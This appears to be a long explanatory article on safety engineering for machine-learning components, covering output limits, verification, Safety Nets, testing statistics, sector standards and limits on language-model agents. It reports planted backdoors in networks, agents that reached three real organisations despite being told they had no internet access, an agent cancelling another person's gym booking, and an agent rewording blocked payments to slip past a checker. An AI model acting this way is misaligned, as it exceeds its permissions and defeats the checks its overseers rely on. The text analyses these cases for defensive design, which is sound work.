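The vehicle with the low gear drives on a flat floor, and a barrier keeps it away from the wall. Its speed controller may fail because of a gap in the training data, a software bug or a damaged memory chip. Whatever the cause, the vehicle's speed stays between 0 and 0.3 m/s. An engineer can examine this range of speeds in an afternoon without looking at the network.

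The reply moves the safety claim from the network to the gear and the barrier. Engineers can list how these might fail, such as a gear tooth breaking or a forklift bending the barrier. Similarly, the optocoupler's isolation depends on its insulating barrier, not on the signal that crosses it.

The condition for the reply to hold is fairly simple. Let P be the set of permitted outputs and H(s) the set of outputs that are harmless in situation s. The reply holds if:

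P ⊆ H(s) for every situation s

Every permitted output must be harmless in every situation the system can encounter. The slow vehicle satisfies this condition, but the insulin pump does not, because even giving no insulin can cause harm.

With a safety filter, the permitted outputs change with the situation, so the reply holds for the speed controller as long as the filter works and has an accurate measurement of the situation.

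The reply fails for a camera system that supplies this measurement, because designers cannot block the system from reporting that the aisle is clear. The reply can also fail if a component gets around its limits, which is a particular concern with software agents.

The reply is therefore convincing for a learned component that chooses among actions that are all safe, but it does not help with a component that has to be right. For components that have to be right, engineers have tried to learn more about the network itself by checking all its inputs, using models that people can read, or running a very large number of tests.

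### Checking every input

**Formal verification** means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property for every input in some range. One method is to pass whole ranges of numbers through the network in place of single values. Suppose a very small speed controller calculates:

speed = 0.8 × distance − 0.5, or zero if this is negative

If a person is between 1.0 and 1.5 metres away, the speed must be between 0.3 and 0.7 m/s. The vehicle can stop within 1 metre when travelling at about 1.2 m/s, so this one calculation proves that the controller is safe at every distance in the range, including the infinitely many that nobody has tested.

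Real networks combine thousands or millions of such calculations, and the ranges can become too wide to prove anything useful. More exact methods take much longer. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes Reluplex, a program that proved ten properties of early networks for aircraft collision avoidance. The computation it needs grows exponentially with the size of the network. In a later comparison of methods for the same task, no tool could both settle every case and handle large networks.

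Camera networks are even harder to verify because engineers can't easily write down the property they want to prove. They usually settle for local robustness, meaning that small changes to a particular image do not change the network's answer. Bensalem and colleagues report that methods for checking this can handle only a limited number of neurons or a limited number of changing inputs. A proof would also cover only slight variations on that one image. If the network misses a crouching worker in the image, the proof might show only that it misses the worker in those variations too.

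Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, avoid these difficulties by choosing a task with a known answer for every input. They study ACAS X, a family of systems that give pilots or drones advice on avoiding other aircraft. Its designers calculated the best advice in advance and stored it in a table. Even a heavily reduced version of the table needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while a recent flight management computer has 512 MB. A neural network trained to reproduce the table can take up much less space, but it will get some entries wrong.

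A **Safety Net** corrects those entries. Engineers build and use one as follows:

1. They train a network to reproduce the advice in the table.
2. They run the network on every input in the table and compare its advice with the correct answer.
3. They store each input that the network gets wrong, with its correct answer, in a smaller lookup table.
4. In flight, the system rounds its measurements to the nearest input in the original table. It uses the lookup table if that input is there, and the network if it is not.

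The combined system therefore gives the correct advice for every input in the original table. A poor network makes the lookup table longer but doesn't make the system less safe. Memorising the training data, usually a concern, is not a problem here because the network's only task is to memorise the table.

Christensen and colleagues built Safety Nets for two simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X. HCAS advises on turning, and VCAS on climbing and descending.

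| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs checked for each network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Share the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the lookup tables | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both would fit on current flight hardware. On a desktop computer, both take less than a ten-thousandth of a second to produce advice that ACAS X updates about once a second.

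The evidence that the method saves memory is weaker than it looks, because the 4 GiB figure is for a fuller system than the ones tested. HCAS has about 2.15 million inputs, so a plain list with one byte of advice for each would take about 2 MiB, less than half the size of its Safety Net. The same kind of list for VCAS would take about 35 MiB. Christensen and colleagues expect that more compact storage could shrink the VCAS Safety Net to about 20 MiB. They present their results as a demonstration of the method, not an estimate for a certified product.

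A full-scale version would be much larger. HCAS assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, while the real standard covers speeds from 0 to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that each part of the full horizontal system would have about 1.2 billion inputs. If the network still got 99.65 percent of them right:

entries in the lookup table = 1.2 billion × 0.0035 ≈ 4.2 million

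At the current 210 bytes per entry, that would take about 880 MB for one part alone. Storing each entry in 13 bytes would reduce this to about 55 MB.

The guarantee also says nothing about whether the rounding is safe. Suppose the warehouse vehicle had a table with an entry for every 0.5 m/s and every 0.5 metres. It is travelling at 1.2 m/s, and a person is 0.9 metres away. The nearest entry is for 1 m/s and 1 metre:

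floor needed at 1 m/s = 1 × 0.5 + 1² ÷ 4 = 0.75 metres
floor needed at 1.2 m/s = 1.2 × 0.5 + 1.2² ÷ 4 = 0.96 metres

The entry allows the vehicle to continue because 0.75 is less than 1, but the vehicle already needs 0.96 metres to stop and has only 0.9.

Designers can cover the gaps between table entries by always rounding the speed up and the distance down, since a slower vehicle or a more distant person is never more dangerous. Aircraft may have no safe direction for rounding, because a small change in another aircraft's heading could change the best advice from "turn left" to "turn right". An earlier kind of Safety Net divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes and tried to prove that the network's advice was acceptable throughout each one. This also covers the gaps, but the researchers applied it only to encounters with fixed speeds and no time left before the closest approach.

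Within these limits, Safety Nets do answer the argument from unlisted failures. The engineers list every input that the network gets wrong, so a complete list turns out to be possible after all. Whether they can make one depends mainly on the number of inputs. For the warehouse vehicle's speed controller, with speed in steps of 0.1 m/s and distance in steps of 0.1 metres up to 20 metres:

inputs = 21 × 201 = 4,221

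A laptop could check these in a moment. Now consider a tiny black-and-white camera image of 100 by 100 pixels, each with 256 possible shades:

inputs = 256^10,000 ≈ 10^24,082

No computer could check them all, and there is no table of correct answers to check against. If the company had such a table, it would not need to train a network to find people.

### Models that people can read

In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, Varshney (2016) proposes a different way to make a learned component safe by design. The paper takes four general strategies from safety engineering and looks for an equivalent of each in machine learning. The last column applies these strategies to the warehouse vehicle.

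| Strategy | Ordinary example | In machine learning | Warehouse vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | Fill an airship with a gas other than hydrogen | Use models that people can understand, and leave out inputs that do not cause the outcome | A short list of speed rules |
| Safety reserves | Make a part stronger than its load requires | Train for the worst plausible conditions as well as the average | Choose the camera network that copes best with bad light |
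| Safe fail | Fit a fuse | Let the model decline to answer | Stop when the camera system is unsure |
| Procedural safeguards | Audits, training and warnings | Software that guides its users, with open code and data | An outside review of the training photographs |

Varshney favors readable models because a complex model may learn quirks in its training data that disappear when conditions change. Suppose workers rarely used aisle 7 during data collection, and the speed controller learned to go faster there. If the controller is a list of twenty rules, an engineer will notice "in aisle 7, ignore the distance" and delete it. The same behavior is harder to find in a neural network, where it may be spread across thousands of numbers.

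The model itself has to be readable. Varshney and Alemzadeh do not count explanations produced afterwards for a complex model as inherently safe design, because the explanation is not the rule the model uses. For example, a program might attribute the camera network's output to the head and shoulders when the network also relied on the colour of the floor.

Readable models weaken the argument from unlisted failures, because an engineer can go through the rules one at a time and ask what each could do wrong. But in the strict sense, a readable model removes some causes of failure and leaves the hazard in place. Removing hydrogen from an airship makes a hydrogen fire impossible, while a vehicle with twenty clear speed rules can still hit somebody if one of the rules or the distance measurement is wrong.

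The approach is also least useful where engineers need it most, in tasks such as recognising a crouching worker from thousands of pixels. A person can read a rule about speed and distance, but no short list of rules describes how to recognise the worker. Varshney accepts that readable models may be less accurate under familiar conditions, which for the camera system could mean missing more people.

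The safety-reserve strategy is easier to apply to a camera network. Varshney suggests comparing a model's error rate in each possible condition with the lowest rate that any model could achieve there, and minimising the worst ratio or the worst difference. Suppose the company is choosing between two networks, and low sun affects 1 percent of encounters:

| | Missed in normal light | Missed in low sun | Missed on average | Worst ratio to the best possible |
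|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.1% | 2% | – | – |
| Network A | 0.1% | 6% | 0.16% | 3 |
| Network B | 0.2% | 3% | 0.23% | 2 |

Ordinary training would favour network A, which has the better average. Varshney's method would favour network B, which would be the better choice if the company doubted its estimate of how often low sun occurs. The method covers only conditions that somebody has thought to include, so it does not complete the list of failures either.

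Letting a model decline to answer has a related weakness. A model's confidence is usually low when an input is close to the boundary between two answers. Varshney points out that this is a poor guide in regions with no training data, where the boundary's position is largely a guess. An unusual image could be far from the boundary, and the network would then have high confidence with no data to support it. Varshney would always have a person examine rare cases, which suits medical scans better than moving vehicles, because a vehicle has time only to stop.

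### How much can testing prove?

Engineers who can't see inside a component can still count how often it fails. Suppose the camera system misses a person with probability p, and each test is independent. The probability that it passes n tests without a miss is:

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

If np is 3, this probability is about 5 percent. After n tests with no failures, engineers can therefore be 95 percent confident that:

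p < 3 ÷ n

This bound has the same attraction as an output limit, since it requires no knowledge of the network's internal failures. The difficulty is the number of tests. Aircraft designers often aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours. To show this by testing alone, they would need:

hours without a failure = 3 × 1,000,000,000 = 3 billion
years without a failure = 3 billion ÷ 8,766 ≈ 340,000

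A fleet of 1,000 machines running day and night would still take 340 years to complete the test. If a single failure occurred during the test, the total would rise to about 4.7 billion machine-hours, or 540,000 machine-years. Strictly, any change to the network would mean starting the test again.

Less demanding targets also require very long tests. Safety integrity level 3, the level used in the freight train study, allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. By the same calculation, a single train would have to run for about 3,400 years without a failure to show that it meets this target.

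Simulation can shorten the wait. If 1,000 computers each ran a simulated warehouse at 100 times normal speed, they would complete 3 billion hours in under three and a half years. But the result would apply to the simulated warehouse, not necessarily to a real one. If the programmers never included a worker leaning out from a ladder, the simulation would provide no evidence about that situation.

A more basic problem with giving a network a failure rate is that its mistakes are mostly systematic, since the same image produces the same mistake every time. Railway engineers distinguish systematic failures, which come from mistakes in the specification or design, from random ones, such as a broken wire. A guide to an earlier edition of EN 50129, published in Slovenia by SIST (2010), describes systematic failures as "non quantifiable" and calls for controlling them through careful processes and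 technical measures. The randomness in a network's failures comes from the people and objects that happen to appear in front of the camera, so a measured rate depends on the warehouse as well as the network.

The railway guide's position seems too strict if it means that test results are worthless. A camera system that has missed nobody in 100,000 realistic encounters is clearly better than one that has missed fifty. Test results can also give the failure rate of one channel in a redundant system, where the rate may not need to be very low. But even a very low failure rate does not remove the hazard.

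### Faults that somebody has hidden

These calculations assume that the tests are a fair sample of the inputs the network will receive. Somebody who wanted the network to fail could make this assumption false. The railway guide calls a fault dormant until some input or condition activates it. A malicious supplier could plant such a fault by training the camera network to work normally except when a certain pattern appears on a jacket, and ordinary tests would almost certainly not include that pattern.

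*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that such a fault can be practically impossible to find. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who can only try inputs and observe outputs cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. For some simple types of model, the same is true of someone who can inspect every number in the network.

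This result concerns deliberate sabotage, and it rules out a general promise that enough testing or inspection will reveal every fault in a network. It does not show that ordinary training produces such faults, and accidental weaknesses, such as failing to detect people who crouch, are often easy to find once somebody looks for them. A company that buys its camera network from a supplier therefore has to consider who trained it and who could have altered it since.

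Safety Nets are an exception because they have few enough inputs to check them all. The system also rounds every measurement to one of those inputs before the network receives it, so no unchecked input could activate a hidden fault. Limits on outputs instead restrict what a fault can do once activated. A supplier could secretly train the speed controller to drive at full speed towards anyone with a particular badge, but the low gear limits full speed to 0.3 m/s.

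## What do regulators and standards accept?

A low gear limits what a sabotaged speed controller can do, and a laser scanner can stop the warehouse vehicle when its camera system misses a worker. In many industries, a regulator or customer decides whether such safeguards are enough. Most ask for some combination of limits around the learned component (bounding), an independent way of doing the same job (redundancy), and keeping the component out of jobs where its failure could kill somebody (restricted use).

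Their documents also differ in legal force. A regulation is law, a standard binds a company only if a law, regulator or contract refers to it, and a discussion paper is not binding. Several of the documents on learned components are still drafts.

### Crewed spaceflight

NASA (2023) requires crewed spacecraft to tolerate at least one failure without a catastrophic event. A catastrophic event is one that kills or permanently disables someone on board, or one that destroys a major part of the spacecraft and could cause such harm. The requirement covers software as well as hardware. This edition of the standard was still current in June 2026.

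Emergency equipment does not count towards failure tolerance, because it acts only after things have gone wrong and may not be enough, as when a fire overwhelms an extinguisher. Ending a mission early with the normal systems can count. On the warehouse vehicle, stopping with the ordinary brakes would count, but an airbag that inflated on hitting somebody would not.

NASA also treats common-mode software failure as credible, so a project must include it in the hazard analysis. In this type of common-cause failure, every copy of a program meets the same unexpected condition. For example, if four flight computers run the same program and it tries to divide by zero, all four may stop at once, leaving no working computer to outvote the others. NASA explains in a technical bulletin that software reflects a model of real-world events that nobody can fully prove or predict, and that spacecraft usually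 carry only one main flight program, even if several computers run it.

For each catastrophic hazard that such a failure could cause, the project chooses one of three strategies, in order of effectiveness:

1. Something else fully controls the hazard, such as different software or manual control by the crew.
2. The software recovers before anyone comes to harm, for example by restarting.
3. NASA accepts the remaining risk by granting a variance, which is formal permission to depart from the requirement.

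Only the first two count as failure tolerance. The second depends on how long the system has before harm becomes unavoidable. Suppose the warehouse vehicle's camera software crashes and takes 3 seconds to restart, while the vehicle keeps moving:

time available = (distance to person − stopping distance) ÷ speed
person 8 metres away, at 2 m/s: (8 − 2) ÷ 2 = 3 seconds
person 4 metres away, at 2 m/s: (4 − 2) ÷ 2 = 1 second
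person 4 metres away, at 1 m/s: (4 − 0.75) ÷ 1 = 3.25 seconds

Restarting is too slow to protect anyone less than 8 metres away at 2 m/s, but just quick enough to protect someone 4 metres away at 1 m/s. It does not help if the camera network is running normally but misses a crouching worker, because the restarted network would miss the worker again. A project would usually need the first strategy for a learned component with that kind of flaw.

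NASA's strategies for controlling common-mode software failure do not include design for minimum risk. NASA requires careful development but does not accept it as a control for such failures, because software has failed on past missions despite rigorous development and testing. Careful development can still help justify a variance, for instance for a part of the flight when there is no time to recover. NASA will not approve a blanket variance, so each request must address specific hazards.

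The evidence NASA considers for a variance includes strict coding standards, analysis of which code paths the tests covered, and an independent moderator for critical code reviews. Much of this evidence depends on people being able to read the program and follow what it does. A reviewer can check the code that runs a neural network, but learns little from it about whether the network will recognise a crouching worker. NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance* acknowledges that ordinary code coverage does not apply to such systems.

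The same guidance recommends limiting AI to uses that are not safety-critical, unless the appropriate authority has approved a safety case and risk controls. A safety case documents the hazards, the measures against them, the operating conditions and the remaining risk. NASA's reason is that "no provable means yet exists to certify AI/ML for safety-critical roles". A project that proposes a safety-critical use has to justify it and explain whether anything checks the AI's actions.

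Mars missions show what a restricted role can look like, although their software used rules and formulae written by people. *Case Studies in Verifying Spacecraft Autonomy* (Prokop, Dorney and colleagues) describes AEGIS, a program that chooses interesting rocks for a rover's camera or laser. AEGIS combines bounding with restricted use, because it has its own checks to stop it pointing the camera at the Sun or firing the laser at the rover, and the mission could continue without it.

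Another program, DIMES, estimated how fast two Mars landers were drifting sideways so that rockets could correct the drift. The requirements allowed it to give no estimate up to 10 percent of the time, but required wrong estimates to occur less than 0.1 percent of the time. A lander might survive without a correction, while a wrong correction could ruin a landing that would otherwise have succeeded. The warehouse camera system cannot withhold an answer that often, because the vehicle would have to stop each time.

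European space engineers also favour bounding learned components. The machine learning handbook from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS, 2024) treats an AI function as part of a larger system that may also contain conventional programs. It includes guidance on safety cages, which are conventional limits around a learned function.

### Aviation

Aviation authorities base the effort they require from software developers on the worst effect a failure of the software could have. Developers assign each item a level from A to E, where E means a failure would not affect safety. The other four levels are as follows.

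| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Within EASA's initial limit for machine learning? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as losing the aircraft | No |
| B | Hazardous, such as killing or seriously injuring a few people | No |
| C | Major, such as a significant loss of safety margin | Yes |
| D | Minor, such as slightly more work for the crew | Yes |

The limit comes from *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published by EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency. EASA set it because there is little experience of using the guidance in operation, and because nobody has yet established an acceptable way to show compliance with some demanding objectives at the highest levels. EASA plans to reconsider the limit as experience grows. The guidance sets similar limits for air traffic systems.

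EASA also limits the credit designers can claim for redundancy. In conventional aircraft development, two independent items that can each do a job may sometimes have a lower assurance level than a single item would need. EASA does not allow such reductions for items within an AI component. This seems sensible, since two networks may both miss the same crouching person. The wording appears to allow credit for a conventional backup outside the AI component, although the developer would still have to show that the backup was independent.

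"Level 1 & 2" in the title refers to how people and AI share the work, which EASA treats separately from the consequences of failure. At Level 1 the AI assists a person, and at Level 2 it can make decisions or act under human oversight. A Level 1 system can still be safety-critical. For example, a program that only identifies runway signs may lead a pilot onto the wrong runway if it misreads one and the pilot relies on it. EASA (2026) warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough.

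According to Christensen and colleagues, researchers have shown that machine learning can be compatible with conventional development assurance up to level C in selected applications, including the classification of runway signs. This evidence concerns development methods and does not mean that every such system is approved to fly. Christensen and colleagues consider the standard methods of checking software insufficient at higher levels. Their own Safety Nets take advantage of a task with a complete table of correct answers, which most learned components do not have.

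EASA's guidance recommends monitoring a learned component's output and handing over to a traditional backup, much like the safety filters in ASTM F3269. This is because engineers may not be able to explain the component fully or complete every check on how it learned. Monitoring can make up only for gaps in those two areas, not for a missing safety assessment or poor information security. After planning the other work, the developer must decide whether to add such protection, which is more likely to be necessary where the AI has more authority or a more critical job.

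EASA expects engineers to examine the training data, test the model and describe the conditions in which it works, even when the model has a safety filter. This is stricter than the usual argument for such a filter, which is that engineers need not prove anything about the model. One good reason for the stricter requirement is that the filter may depend on some of the same sensors and assumptions as the model.

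These objectives have already had a role in certification. After receiving a proposal to use a neural network in a certification project, EASA issued a special condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022). Special conditions add requirements where the existing ones do not adequately cover a new technology. Under this one, applicants had to demonstrate that they met the objectives in the first issue of the guidance, among other requirements.

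EASA is still developing more general rules. In November 2025, it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA presents the proposal as a response to the European Union's AI Act and expects it to maintain the current level of safety. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, and that EASA planned a second one in 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

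The guidance is also changing. Issue 02, which contains the limit on levels A and B, dates from March 2024. EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue in June and accepted comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems, which may operate with no person present. The broader scope does not necessarily mean EASA will accept such systems in more critical jobs.

The US FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes "learned" AI, which developers train and then freeze, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in use. A frozen model is easier to assess because the version in the aircraft is the one engineers tested. The FAA favours starting with lower-risk uses and building up experience, so its approach is closest to restricted use. The roadmap sets a direction for later work but does not provide a complete method for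 approving a system.

Manufacturers and authorities are also writing a joint standard through SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE. It is numbered ARP6983 (originally AS6983) in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, describes AI as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" unlike other aircraft software. Doran and Reif's repeated tests with a single image showed that this is not true of every network.

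ED-324 has taken longer than planned. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft between August and mid-September 2025. Slides from that period by SAE International & EUROCAE (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, while the working group's page gave 31 December 2026. In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues still described the standard as forthcoming. Developers can use the draft to prepare, but they cannot yet assume that following it will satisfy an authority.

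### Cars and general industry

ISO's main document on AI in road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024. A PAS, or publicly available specification, lets ISO release guidance before there is agreement on a full international standard. It can remain in use for up to six years, after which ISO must turn it into another kind of document or withdraw it.

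ISO/PAS 8800 extends two car safety standards to AI. ISO 26262 covers faults in a car's electronics, and ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken. Under ISO/PAS 8800, a car maker works out what the vehicle needs from the AI component, turns this into safety requirements, and manages the training and test data accordingly. It then organizes the evidence into an assurance argument, a structured explanation of why the remaining risk is acceptable, and keeps monitoring the component in use.

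The specification allows learned components in critical jobs and treats redundancy and monitoring as possible measures among others. Because AI outputs will sometimes be wrong even when the hardware works, the car maker has to reduce the resulting risk to an acceptable level. This is practical for city driving, where no simple sensor can judge which pedestrians will step into the road. It also relies more on judgement than a fixed limit does, because somebody has to decide whether the car maker's safety argument is convincing.

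General industry relies on functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. The National Academies cite IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard for electronic safety systems, and ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI. A technical report provides information but sets no requirements.

TR 5469 classifies AI by its technology and its use. The technology is Class I if existing functional safety standards can deal with it, Class II if they can do so only with additional methods, and Class III if nobody has identified suitable methods. The use is level A if the AI is part of a safety function, level B if it helps engineers develop a safety system, level C if it can affect a safety function indirectly, and level D if separation and other controls prevent it from affecting one.

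The warehouse vehicle's camera system would be at level A if the emergency stop depended on it. If a laser scanner controlled the emergency stop instead, the learned speed controller could still be at level C, because reckless driving would make the vehicle rely on the scanner more often. Suppose the scanner fails on 1 in every 10,000 occasions when the vehicle needs it:

good controller: 10 occasions a year ÷ 10,000 = 0.001 accidents a year
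reckless controller: 1,000 occasions a year ÷ 10,000 = 0.1 accidents a year

With the same scanner, the reckless controller causes 100 times as many accidents as the other. A limit makes the component's quality irrelevant only if the limit never fails. This supports EASA's decision to expect checks on the learned component even when it has an output monitor.

TR 5469 favours bounding because the developer has to show much less about an AI that is separate from the safety function. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still a draft in 2025, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. As a technical specification, it could set requirements that companies write into contracts, which a technical report such as TR 5469 cannot do.

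### Nuclear power

In September 2024, the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It sets out shared principles but does not add to any country's requirements.

The regulators advise developers to consider both how serious an AI failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has. A program that adjusts a reactor's cooling without human approval could rank high on both, so it would need much stronger evidence and protection than a program that searches old maintenance reports for an engineer, which ranks low on both.

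AI poses a problem for nuclear operators because its failures can be hard to predict and there is no well-established way to estimate their probability. The paper therefore encourages designers to use established nuclear practice to manage the consequences of failure through the design of the whole system. This favours bounding the AI, providing independent protection, and restricting its use where the consequences of failure would be severe. Sizewell B took a similar approach to conventional software, pairing a complex protection channel with a simple hard-wired one.

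The approach works best when the plant has a protection system that does not depend on the AI. If operators came to rely on an AI program to detect an unusual condition that nothing else measured, the program would become part of the protection system, whatever its official role.

### Machinery

EU Regulation 2023/1230 is the only document here that will apply directly to the warehouse vehicle if the company buys it in the European Union. Unlike most of the other documents, it is binding law. It replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027.

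Makers of most machines can assess their own compliance, but the regulation requires an independent body to take part in the assessment if a safety function uses machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". This covers safety components sold separately and those built into a machine. The legislators reasoned that such systems depend on data, can be opaque, and may act autonomously or connect to other systems, all of which could make harm more likely or more severe.

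The regulation also requires that a machine with self-evolving behaviour must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. The manufacturer has to set the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment, and neither the operator nor the machine's learning may change the settings in a way that could create a hazard.

Suppose the vehicle's filter starts with the 2.5-metre margin that allows for errors in the measured distance. After a month without an accident, the software learns to make deliveries faster by reducing the margin to 2 metres, which removes that allowance. The regulation would prohibit this change. The software could still learn a quicker route, as long as it stayed within the approved space and kept the 2.5-metre margin.

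The phrase "self-evolving" applies less clearly to a camera network that the manufacturer trains and then freezes. It could cover only models that keep learning after sale, or any behaviour that came from machine learning. The narrower reading would leave a serious gap, since a frozen network can miss crouching workers as consistently as one that keeps learning.

### Weapons

MIL-STD-882E, the US military standard with the five-step order of safety measures, assigns software to one of five control categories based on how much control the software has and whether anything can correct it in time. The standard combines the category with the severity of the possible accident into a criticality index, and software with an index of 1 requires the most work.

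| Category | Software's control over the hazard | Index if somebody could die | Index if the worst injury is a permanent partial disability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Nothing can intervene in time | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | An independent safety mechanism or a person has time to intervene | 1 | 2 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Something else must complete the command, and independent mechanisms cover each hazard | 2 | 3 |
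| 4. Influential | It supplies information but does not act on it | 3 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | None | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, developers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. Index 2 drops the code analysis, and index 3 also drops the design analysis. Control is used in place of probability because the chance of a single software function failing is difficult to determine, and past data are not a sound basis for estimating it.

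Bounding and redundancy both improve a component's classification under these categories, but a single protective device helps less than a designer might expect. Suppose the warehouse vehicle could kill somebody. With no independent protection, its learned speed controller would be in category 1. Adding a laser scanner that can stop the vehicle would move the controller to category 2, but its index would still be 1. If the designers also made the vehicle so slow that the worst injury was a permanent partial disability, the index would change to 2, which is less critical.

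That difference is especially useful for a neural network, because analysing its code reveals little about its mistakes. If the developers do not complete the work for index 1, the standard classes the software's contribution as high risk, and someone with the necessary authority has to decide whether to accept that risk. NASA's variance also requires a named person or office to take responsibility for what the engineers could not show.

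### How the sectors compare

The table compares the rules by applying them to the warehouse vehicle, though most of them cover other machines. The middle column assumes a conventional filter can keep the vehicle safe whatever the speed controller commands. The last column assumes the vehicle has no other way to find people, and that missing someone could kill them.

| Document | Speed controller inside a filter | Camera system with no backup |
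|---|---|---|
| NASA's failure-tolerance rule | The filter can provide tolerance to the controller's failures | Needs a variance |
| EASA's Issue 02 | Possible at level C or below | Outside the initial limit |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Possible with an assurance argument | Possible, but needs a much stronger argument |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Level C or D, depending on separation | Level A, where Class III technology has no suitable methods |
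| EU Regulation 2023/1230 | The filter performs the safety function | Needs an independent assessment if the system is self-evolving |
| MIL-STD-882E | Category 2 | Category 1 |

Nearly all of these bodies accept a learned component more readily when something conventional can prevent its mistakes from causing harm. They become more cautious as safety depends more on the component being right, and the railway standard EN 50129 follows the same pattern. Redundancy helps if the second channel is different enough, but NASA expects copies of a program to fail together, and EASA gives no reduction for redundancy within an AI component.

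Restricting the use of AI can also prevent safety improvements. EASA points out that some AI applications can reduce existing risks or improve safety in ways that conventional methods cannot. If a camera network would prevent ten accidents for every one it caused, keeping it out of aircraft until the evidence was perfect could do more harm than good. A company can avoid part of this problem by adding the network to an existing protection and ensuring that the network cannot disable it.

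Cars are the main exception to the general caution. ISO/PAS 8800 allows a learned component to do a critical job without a fully capable conventional backup, because no such backup exists for much of what a driver does. Safety Nets are also an exception, because engineers can find and correct every mistake in the table before the system goes into use.

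## Can the actions of a language-model agent be bounded?

On the warehouse vehicle, a low gear or a laser scanner can keep a learned component's mistakes from causing harm. A language model produces text, and a surrounding program turns some of that text into actions, such as sending an email or changing a file. Developers call the combination an agent. It has no such hardware to limit it, so developers have to limit it through the software and accounts it can use.

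### What a software agent can do

An agent's **action space** is the set of things it can do that change something outside it. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (Cao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) lists database changes, calls to other programs, file operations and messages. Planning does not count, because it changes nothing outside the agent. In the paper's example, the written definition of a code-review agent allows two tools, one to read a proposed change and one to post a comment. It also limits the agent to 10 steps and 50,000 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

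Suppose the warehouse company uses an agent to handle its suppliers' invoices. The action space has five parts:

- **Tools:** the agent can open invoices, search orders and draft payments.
- **Permissions:** these determine which records each tool can read or change.
- **Network access:** this determines which other computers the agent can reach.
- **Spending limits:** these cap a single payment and a day's total.
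- **Text that people read:** the agent writes notes to a clerk and emails to suppliers.

An agent may be able to take actions that its designers did not have in mind. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an Australian who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class and asked an agent whether it could move him up. The gym's ordinary booking page did not let users cancel other people's reservations, but the system behind it accepted the agent's command to remove the person at the front of the queue without checking whether the agent had the right to do so. The user immediately asked the agent to reverse this, but it could not.

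Telling an agent about a limit does not enforce it. Lu and Bengio also describe security tests of agents built on Anthropic's Claude models. The agents were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test machines connected, and the agents gained unauthorised access to three real organisations.

### Three ways to limit payments

The company can remove the invoice agent's ability to send payments by not giving it a bank credential, such as a password or digital key. The agent drafts payments, and a clerk sends them. As long as the agent cannot get a credential elsewhere, none of its outputs can send money without the clerk's approval, so this limit passes the earlier test for removing that hazard.

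The agent can still draft a wrong payment that the clerk approves. Suppose it drafts 200 payments a week, 1 in 100 is wrong, and the clerk catches 9 out of 10 of those:

wrong payments = 200 × 52 × 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 10 a year

A clerk who sees 99 good drafts for every bad one may stop reading closely. If the clerk caught only half the errors, the company would make about 52 wrong payments a year. Checking would also take nearly 7 hours a week at 2 minutes per draft.

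**Making only permitted actions expressible.** The company could instead let the agent send payments, but only through a form where it picks an approved supplier and one of that supplier's unpaid invoices. Ordinary software fills in the bank account and the amount, then removes the invoice from the list. The agent cannot pay a stranger's account because the form has no field for an account number. Cao and colleagues favour this approach, which excludes unsafe operations by construction, so nothing has to detect them afterwards.

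The company can work out the worst case without knowing why the agent might go wrong. If the company has £180,000 of unpaid invoices, the worst case is that the agent pays them all today. That might leave the company short of cash, so it could set a daily limit of £20,000. The protection fails if the agent can also add suppliers to the approved list.

**Checking each proposed action.** The agent can propose any payment, and a checker passes or blocks it, like the safety filter on the vehicle. A simple program can enforce a rule such as "no payment above £5,000". Judging whether an invoice is genuine may need another learned component, which will sometimes be wrong.

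Repeated attempts make such errors more serious. Suppose the checker blocks 95 percent of bad payments, and the agent rewords a blocked payment and tries again, up to 20 times. If each check is independent:

chance that a bad payment gets through = 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Real checks will not be fully independent, but the company should still make the agent stop after one or two blocked payments.

| Hazard | No bank credential | Approved payments only | Checker on every payment |
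|---|---|---|---|
| Money leaves without a person's approval | Removed | Remains | Remains |
| Money goes to an unknown account | Remains if the clerk misses it | Removed | Remains if the checker misses it |
| A supplier gets paid for goods that never arrived | Remains if the clerk misses it | Remains | Remains if the checker misses it |
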